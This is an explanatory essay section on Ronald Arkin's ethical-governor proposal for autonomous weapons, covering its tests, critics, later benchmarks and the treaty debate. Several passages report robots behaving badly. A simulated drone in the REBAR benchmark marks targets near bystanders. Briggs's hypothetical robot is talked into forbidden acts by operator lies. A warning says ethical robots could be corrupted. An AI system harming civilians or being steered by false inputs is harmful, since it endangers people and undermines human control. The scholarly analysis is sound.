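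A table has advantages over an officer's judgment under pressure, because lawyers can inspect it in advance and it gives the same result every time. But proportionality depends on the advantage a particular attack will bring in the circumstances. The table sets a necessity level for a whole class of targets before most of the relevant facts are known, so it cannot distinguish a convoy carrying missiles from one carrying blankets.

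More sophisticated arithmetic does not remove the difficulty. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) compared two invented scenarios for an autonomous weapon. They scored each for force protection, their stand-in for military advantage, and for proportionality. A scenario dominated by force protection averaged 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, while an ethically more complex one averaged 8 and 10. To rank the scenarios, they had to weight the two scores. When they derived the weights from variation in the simulated data alone, force protection received 0.54 and proportionality 0.46, and the first scenario ranked higher, with 9.94 against 8.92. When they also used an expert's prior expectations, the weights became 0.07 and 0.93, and the second scenario ranked higher, with 9.86 against 4.77. The underlying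 scores had not changed, so the choice of weighting method alone reversed the recommendation. In Arkin's table, the equivalent choice is where to draw the line between permissible and forbidden.

### Correct inputs

Given correct inputs, the software applied its rules in the intended order, blocked an attack that a rule forbade, found a less harmful way to carry out another attack, and could report why it refused. The runs were useful because they showed that a governor of this kind can be built and that humans can trace its decisions. But Arkin's group wrote the constraints, the weapon figures and the scenarios, so the runs mainly confirm that the program did what its designers intended.

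The technical report gives no error rates, and no real aircraft flew in the tests. Nobody compared the governor with soldiers facing the same scenes. In the cemetery scenario, the governor held its fire, as the soldiers had in the incident the scenario was based on. This one matching decision can't replace such a comparison, because Arkin's thesis requires the governor to do better than soldiers.

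The tests' most important omission is perception, since in both scenarios the aircraft had already identified the enemy correctly. Arkin and colleagues call accurate target identification in the confusion of battle "a major assumption" of the research, though they believe it will eventually be possible. They later described it as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations".

Akay and colleagues imagine a weapon that identifies targets with 85% precision, so 15 of every 100 objects it labels as targets are something else. A governor with flawless logic would still approve attacks on all 15 misidentified objects if they were in a kill zone, matched an obligation and had nothing protected nearby. The certainty threshold τ would help only if the perception system assigned lower certainty to the labels that were more likely to be wrong.

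Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, raises a broader version of this problem and discusses Arkin's design. Systems of this kind start from facts such as "that soldier is surrendering", but working out those facts may be harder than applying the rule. To illustrate, Briggs imagines a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that its operator does not own. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower. But when the operator tells it to go straight ahead, it drives into the tower, because nobody has programmed it to work out that consequence.

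Briggs then repairs the robot several times. One version believes an operator who claims that its sensors are faulty and that the red tower is really green. An improved version trusts its sensors but accepts a lie that the owner has given the tower away. Another stops believing the operator after any forbidden order, which makes it useless to someone who has confused two towers by mistake. The rule is perfect in every version, and each failure comes from what the robot believes about its situation. Arkin's governor also takes in outside intelligence, so a false report that a village had been evacuated could lead it to approve an attack that its rules should have stopped.

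The governor still has some use despite this objection. A soldier can be deceived too, and a rule checker at least applies the law correctly to the information it receives. But the objection means that most of the difficulty lies in the parts of the robot that Arkin's group assumed would work, rather than in the component they tested.

### Later experiments

Tests with physical robots came later, in much simpler settings. Winfield (2014), a roboticist in Bristol, describes a robot that predicts the consequences of its possible actions and tries to keep other robots, which stand in for people, from harm. The experimenters also sent two stand-ins toward a hole at once. According to Elektor's *Professor Alan Winfield*, the robot sometimes saved one, sometimes the other and sometimes both, but in several runs it went back and forth between them and saved neither. Winfield calls it a "minimally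 ethical robot" and does not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

The indecision matters for the governor, which also re-evaluates the situation each time the behaviors propose an action. If the evidence were borderline, an aircraft's governor could alternate between permitting and refusing the action. Neither published scenario tested this, because the identification was clear in both.

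In *Machine Ethics*, a review of the field, Winfield, Michael and colleagues credit Arkin with the earliest practical proposal for an ethical governor, "although not tested on real robots". They knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all proofs of concept in constrained laboratory settings. One had a military theme. Bringsjord and colleagues built a robot that guards a prisoner of war and uses formally verifiable logic to choose whether to answer an attack with violence. Another came from Arkin's own group, which put a governor on a physical, unarmed robot that mediates between a patient and a healthcare adviser. The robot detects when the patient raises their voice or gets up to leave, for example, and responds with speech and gestures.

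Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) warned in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that people could corrupt the abilities that make a robot ethical and use them for harm. Because of this risk, they doubted whether safety-critical robots should have such abilities.

The US military has since paid for tests of its own. In January 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for a two-phase, 24-month program to measure how well autonomous weapons meet ethical and legal standards. The call, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), covers only benchmarks, not weapons or the algorithms that run them. Much as Arkin did, it separates ethical reasoning from the technical performance of object recognition, and it concentrates on the reasoning. When DARPA (2024) announced the seven contractors that December, the program's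 manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

One of the contractors, the software company Kitware (2024), received $3.9 million to test autonomous systems in hundreds of simulated scenarios. In May 2026, members of its team published a benchmark, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated quadcopter searched for military equipment such as a mobile radar. Its 215 configurations varied the number of civilians, their distance from the target and how well the target was hidden. The drone was good at recognizing civilians and enemies, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy configurations. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

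Unlike Arkin's demonstration, this test could produce a bad result, and it did. But an official who looked only at a drone's score could think the drone had improved when it had done worse. The score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the tasks the drone passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of tasks passed. In a worked example, a drone that passes all three tasks scores 30 with full confidence. When it fails the easiest task in the next run, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to two thirds.

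The bystander result bears directly on Arkin's design. The drone's listed conditions for engaging a target cover only the confidence of the detection, views from several angles and consistent labels. The drone could recognize civilians but apparently had no rule that made it hold back near them, which is the kind of rule a governor is meant to supply. However, Diller and colleagues do not cite Arkin, and they did not repeat the test with a governor added. A repeat would have shown how many of the failures a governor prevents and how often it blocks an action that the law allows.

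## Reviews, the dispute over the human standard, and the book's standing

Specialists received the book well. Park, in a reading list for Just Security, describes George Bekey's review in *Computing Reviews* (October 2009) as "very positive" but does not give Bekey's reasons. Bekey had already examined the risks, ethics and design of autonomous military robots with Lin and Abney in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), written for the Office of Naval Research, with which Arkin had also worked.

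The journal *Industrial Robot* reviewed the book in 2010. In an excerpt on the publisher's page, the reviewer calls it "very important for roboticists and policy makers" because it addresses most of the ethical problems that developers of these robots face. Much of the excerpt closely matches an endorsement on the same page by the philosopher James Moor, including the recommendation to "the general public as well as specialists". The reviewer may have borrowed from Moor, or the publisher may have run two texts together, but either way the two recommendations are not independent.

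The lawyer Vik Kanwar was less enthusiastic in *Post-human humanitarian law* (2011), a Harvard National Security Journal essay that discussed Arkin's book with three others from 2009: P. W. Singer's *Wired for War*, William Boothby's *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* and Armin Krishnan's *Killer Robots*. Park rates the essay "somewhat positive". Kanwar concluded from the four books that the arrival of robots on the battlefield should be less of a legal concern than the gradual removal of humans from it. A governor that worked perfectly would not resolve that concern, and it might speed up the removal of humans.

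Two human rights lawyers who commented on the book alongside Park's synopsis explain their doubts more fully. Philip Alston praises Arkin for making the case more systematically than anyone else and for putting the plight of non-combatants at its center. But he finds reducing the laws of war to formulas, or copying the human conscience in a machine, far more problematic than Arkin suggests. He also argues that years of Pentagon funding for this research have helped to soothe the consciences of people who want to minimize "our" casualties and maximize "theirs". This last argument doesn't count against Arkin's thesis, but it does point to the risk that an army could cite the thesis to justify autonomous weapons and then leave out the governor.

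Sarah Knuckey calls the book "foundational" and considers it especially important for people who oppose autonomous weapons because of the harm to civilians. Knuckey also expects some readers, including lawyers, to find Arkin too optimistic, since lawyers had spent the previous decade arguing over what distinction means and when a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities. This is a serious difficulty for programmers, because to write the constraint they must decide questions such as whether a man who stores weapons for insurgents has lost his protection, even if lawyers disagree.

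The publisher's endorsements are a different kind of evidence, because publishers choose them to sell books. Moor wrote the warmest one, predicting "an instant classic". The other two came from people who disagreed with the project. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield, called the book a "must read" but wrote that he and Arkin disagreed about the value of giving a robot an artificial conscience. Robert Sparrow, who had argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a fully autonomous robot's crimes, called the book the most serious attempt yet to explain how to build an "ethical robot". He described Arkin's thesis without accepting it and predicted years of controversy.

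### Is it enough to do better than soldiers?

Arkin's moral argument starts from the claim that soldiers kill non-combatants unlawfully and that training has not stopped them. He argues that robots could do so less often, at least on suitable missions, which would give armies a strong reason to use them. Critics have disputed both the prediction about robots and the conclusion Arkin draws from it.

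The philosopher Ryan Tonkens did both in 2012, though he sympathized with Arkin's motives and agreed that any such robots should have ethical programming. Tonkens first objected that nobody knew whether the machines could behave better than people. Even if they could, he argued, wars with robots in them would not necessarily be more ethical overall, because human soldiers would still be there and would still commit crimes, perhaps more of them as automation complicated their situation. He added that robots were not necessarily the best way to prevent those crimes. Arkin's hope that robots would watch the soldiers beside them addresses part of this objection.

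Heller gives a further reason, beyond Tonkens's objection, to distinguish a robot's conduct in one engagement from its effect on a whole war. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller defends these weapons against most criticisms, but finds one more persuasive than the rest, the fear that they will make it easier for democracies to go to war. Heller thinks critics even understate this risk. They usually point out that robots spare an army's own soldiers, but a government may also fight more readily if it expects to kill fewer civilians. On this view, the better Arkin's design worked, the more tempting war would become. Heller adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, which makes this an objection to modern warfare more than to robots.

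Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, gives the most careful assessment of Arkin's argument and concedes a good deal to it. Sparrow agrees with other critics that robots will not be fit to fight insurgents or urban infantry for the foreseeable future. They would have to tell an assault rifle from a folded umbrella, and even correctly identifying a weapon would not establish that the target was legitimate, because in some places men carry weapons as a point of honor, and old tanks sometimes stand in playgrounds. But there are few civilians in submarine warfare, and tanks and aircraft look different from civilian vehicles on radar and infrared sensors. Sparrow accepts that robots might identify targets more reliably than people do in such settings, and thinks the claim that they never could "simply looks false". The hardest remaining problem in these settings is recognizing an enemy who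 can no longer fight. For instance, a warship whose guns no longer work may look on radar just like one about to fire.

Sparrow's main disagreement is about the standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by saying that other soldiers typically kill three. Sparrow suggests that armies owe civilians full compliance with the law, which they can reasonably demand of soldiers even though soldiers seldom achieve it. Anyone who justifies deploying a robot that is bound to break the law sometimes by saying that soldiers break it more must think that only the number of dead civilians matters. That is a consequentialist view, which judges actions by their results alone, and Sparrow points out that it is especially controversial in the ethics of war.

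The example is convincing about the soldier, who could have killed no civilians at all, but less so about a commander who must choose between two forces. An army that sends 10,000 soldiers into a city knows that some of them will commit crimes, just as it knows that some of its robots will make mistakes. If predictable violations rule out the robots, they seem to rule out the soldiers too. Sparrow can reply that each soldier is able to obey the law and deserves blame for breaking it, which is not true of a machine. But this difference matters more to a court than to a family living where the fighting will take place, who would have good reason to prefer whichever force was less likely to kill them.

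Sparrow considers a version of this reply, based on a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to their own army's more destructive operations. He answers that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either. He is right, so their preference cannot justify an attack. It can still show which of two attacks is worse for them, and Sparrow accepts that it counts to the extent that the expected casualties support it.

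Sparrow's deeper objection would apply even if robots never harmed a civilian. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that the laws of war rest on respect for the people one fights, including the enemy soldiers one may lawfully kill. When a robot chooses whom to kill, no human has faced the victim as a person. But if the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it may show the victim the required respect, much like an officer who fires a cruise missile at people he cannot see. Sparrow therefore falls back on social convention. He argues that most people feel that sending a machine to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and that such shared feelings partly determine what counts as disrespect, as they do with the mutilation of corpses. He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons weaker than its supporters would like, though he thinks it strong enough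 to justify a treaty banning them. The widespread objections to law-abiding robots in Arkin's survey fit this account. But conventions change, and a public that grew used to armed robots might stop finding them disrespectful.

### Real soldiers and the freedom not to fire

In the 2023 article, Heller defends a standard close to Arkin's by arguing that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly, is immune to anger and fear, and does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research show that nobody is like this, least of all in combat. This research gives Arkin's premise about soldiers broader support than one survey of troops in Iraq could, though much of it comes from outside battle.

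When several scholars criticized the article, Heller (2025) spelled out the standard in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of fighting only if it proves that the weapon follows the law there at least as well as soldiers do. Heller expects that machines may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He calls his position openly consequentialist and says he would join the campaign against killer robots if this prediction proved wrong. His standard is looser than Arkin's thesis in that equal performance is enough, but the burden of proof makes it more demanding in practice.

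It may also be a burden that no state can meet at present. Marta Bo, one of the critics, pointed out that there are no good statistics on soldiers' targeting errors with which to compare a machine's error rate. Heller accepts that this concern is legitimate and relies on psychological experiments and records of how accurately soldiers shoot, but neither gives the rate at which soldiers attack the wrong people. Arkin's project has the same gap, because its survey recorded attitudes and minor mistreatment.

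Heller also questions whether following the laws of war takes much specifically human judgment. Most of the laws' categories come in pairs, such as combatant and civilian or fighting and surrendering, and soldiers usually tell them apart by visible signs such as a uniform or raised hands. Heller thinks the rules have to be this simple, or soldiers could not follow them either. This argument supports Arkin's choice of plain predicate logic, at least for wars between uniformed armies. It is much weaker for insurgents, who wear no uniform, and for proportionality, which has no visible sign. Heller grants that some cases need human judgment, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns.

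Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that robots could follow the law better than soldiers, but still oppose them. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never require it. They cite George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War and did not shoot at an enemy soldier running along a trench because the man was holding up his trousers. Orwell saw him as a "fellow-creature" instead of a fascist. A machine built to attack lawful targets would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that armies would always use all the force the law allows, and that no one targeted could hope the attacker would decide to spare them. They value the freedom to choose more than compassion itself, so showing that soldiers are often cruel would not be enough to refute their argument.

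The objection partly misses Arkin's design, because his robot attacks a lawful target only if a human has also written an obligation to do so, and a commander can write few obligations or withdraw them. But nobody writing obligations before a mission would think of a man holding up his trousers, so the objection succeeds where the decision depends on something a person notices only at the last moment. Heller answers that sparing an enemy can also have bad consequences, since that enemy may kill civilians the next day, and that the emotions that lead to mercy come with others that lead to massacre.

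Shany and Shereshevsky allow that their argument could fail if machines "dramatically" outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering. They also think it would weaken if engineers built a machine that sometimes held back as people do, though they see few signs that any state plans to build one. The first concession makes their dispute with Arkin partly one of degree. Arkin would count a modest reduction in civilian deaths strongly in favor of robots, while they would give up human control only for a large one, and nobody has yet measured a reduction of either size.

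### Arkin's moratorium

In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) restates his position for computer scientists, some of whom wanted a ban. He calls the present level of civilian deaths "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and argues that a ban would rule out a possible remedy. He prefers a moratorium, at least until states agree on definitions and researchers establish whether the weapons can save civilians. If the weapons cannot, he is "not averse to a ban".

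Arkin also sets limits on later use. He says robots should fight alongside soldiers rather than replace them, and only on specialized missions in intense wars between states, not in counterinsurgencies. His examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarized zone. Clearing rooms fits these limits badly, because soldiers may find families, wounded fighters and people trying to surrender, and must tell them apart in seconds. Sparrow and Heller think robots are least suited to this kind of urban infantry combat. Guarding a perimeter that civilians have no reason to enter fits the limits much better.

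Arkin wants the moratorium to cover both "development and deployment", but he also calls for a strong research program to find out whether the weapons can meet his standard. A state could hardly find that out without developing something close to the weapon. Arkin presumably means to allow laboratory research but not weapons programs. Inspectors would have difficulty telling the two apart, since much of the relevant work is software.

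Arkin proposes that humans be able to override the robot while it operates. Sparrow had two objections to this kind of safeguard. First, armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can act faster than people and without a radio link, and human supervision removes both advantages. Second, if the robot is supposed to call for help only in doubtful cases, it must first recognize that a case is doubtful, which takes the judgment it lacks. The governor's certainty threshold helps with blurred images, but it would not alert anyone to a clearly visible tank in a playground.

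### The campaign for a treaty

The book entered the policy debate largely through its opponents. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) devoted a section to the ethical governor, one of the mechanisms roboticists had proposed to make autonomous weapons lawful. It concluded that even with such mechanisms, fully autonomous weapons could not meet the requirements of distinction, proportionality and military necessity. The organization's press release, which Common Dreams published as *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012), urged governments to ban the weapons before anyone built them. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt replied within three months in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He opens with the old saying that a sword is never a killer, and so treats the robot as a tool, a view Sparrow would later find hard to refute.

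The campaign's demands have since become more selective. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or inherently operate without meaningful human control, and regulating the rest. Such a treaty would rule out Arkin's room-clearing robot and the simulated aircraft in the scenario about bombing soldiers at a funeral. It might permit a supervised weapon that attacks only tanks or ships, which is close to the kind of use in which Sparrow thinks robots could do well. Human Rights Watch still doubts that machines will ever understand people as well as humans do. But it now adds that killing by machine would violate human dignity even if they could, an objection that improving the governor would not answer.

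The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Midway through its members' review conference in November 2026, 98 states backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On November 20 the conference told its expert group to keep drafting rules until 2028, as the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The states could not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, and left the experts to recommend whether the rules should be binding. There is therefore neither the ban that Sparrow supports nor the moratorium that Arkin proposed.

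### A founding text?

Several specialists describe the book as something close to a founding text. Knuckey calls it "foundational", Alston calls it an "indispensable reference point" for both sides, and Winfield and colleagues credit Arkin with the earliest practical proposal for an ethical governor. Better evidence of the book's standing than this praise is that Sparrow, a critic, organizes most of his survey of the ethical literature as two rounds of debate between "Arkin and his critics".

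The label needs qualifying, however, because machine ethics is older than the book. Arkin cites *Why Machine Ethics?*, a 2006 paper by Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit, for his term "bounded morality", and Sparrow published his argument about responsibility in 2007. The Navy report by Lin and colleagues came out five months before the book, though after Arkin's own technical report of 2007. Kanwar reviewed the book alongside three others on war and weapons from the same year. Arkin added a detailed design for a weapon that checks its own attacks against the law, and the claim that such a weapon might be more humane than a soldier.

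Later work has taken up that claim more than the design. Heller, Shany and Shereshevsky argue about whether a more law-abiding machine would be acceptable, and their arguments don't depend on Arkin's algorithms. The benchmark that Diller and colleagues built for the Pentagon's test program neither cites Arkin nor includes a governor. Arkin's own group reused the governor on an unarmed robot that mediates between patients and their caregivers. Knuckey predicted that later researchers would draw heavily on the book, either to vindicate or to contest it. Philosophers and lawyers have since contested it at length, but the engineers who could vindicate it have mostly worked on other problems.
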